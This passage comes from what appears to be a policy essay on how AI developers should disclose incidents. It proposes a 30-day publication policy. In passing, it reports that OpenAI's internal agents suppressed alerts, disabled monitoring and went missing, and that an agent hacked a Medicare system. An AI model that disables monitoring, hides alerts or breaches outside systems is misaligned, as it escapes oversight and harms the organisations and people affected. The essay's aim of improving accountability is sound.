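Lawyers will also object that disclosures become evidence. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own count of lost agents and its October report that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The European Commission says that reporting an incident does not admit wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The worry is legitimate, but silence gave OpenAI's critics evidence too. The complaint also accuses the company of a lack of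 transparency, and the four-week delay over Medicare drew more anger in the hearing than the agent's fairly simple hack.

The victim may want to delay publication. The emails released in Canberra show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A developer should normally allow the few days a victim may need to repair its systems and tell its own users. It should not let the victim postpone publication indefinitely, because the victim, like the developer, may want to avoid embarrassment. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. One organisation repairing one server should need much less time, so 30 days would be a reasonable limit.

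A board could turn this into a short policy. Staff would phone the affected organisation on the day they confirm an intrusion, and keep calling until a named person there acknowledges the report. The company would report to regulators within the statutory deadlines and publish an account within 30 days, leaving out attack details that would still help an intruder. Only the safety committee could approve an exception. If OpenAI had followed such a policy, Services Australia would have heard by August 12 or soon after, and managers who wanted to wait for more facts would have had to explain why to the directors.
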